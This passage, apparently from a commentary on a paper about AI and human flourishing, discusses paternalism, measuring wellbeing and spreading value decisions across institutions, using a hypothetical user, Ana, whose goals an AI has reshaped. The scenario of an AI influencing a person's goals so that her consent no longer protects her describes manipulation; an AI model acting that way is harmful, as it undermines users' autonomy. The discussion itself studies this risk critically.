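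The paper treats paternalism as a serious danger and distinguishes an AI that imposes its own idea of a good life from one that a person has authorised to hold her to her own higher-order goals. Plain Ana might authorise the AI to refuse to draft anything for her, but reshaped Ana would probably authorise it to keep providing puzzles. Her consent is a weak safeguard once the AI has influenced the goals on which it is based.

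It is also hard to measure whether the AI is helping. The authors say that current tests of flourishing mostly assess a model's answers to single questions, and they call for studies that follow people over time. Such studies could record mood, loneliness, autonomy, resilience and the skills people have gained. If researchers followed reshaped Ana for several years, her mood would look excellent throughout. They might notice that she had stopped writing, but they would need a view about wellbeing to decide whether that mattered when she was so content.

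The authors accept that nobody can define flourishing neutrally, and that any definition will seem harmful to some people. They would therefore spread decisions across many communities and institutions, so that no single company's values shape everyone's AI. This limits both the damage from any one mistake and how much any one theory can achieve. If hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists each controlled a third of the world's resources, and saw no value in what the others did, each group would think the world had lost two thirds of its potential. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a list theorist's ideal novelist would also enjoy much of her life and get many of the things she wanted.
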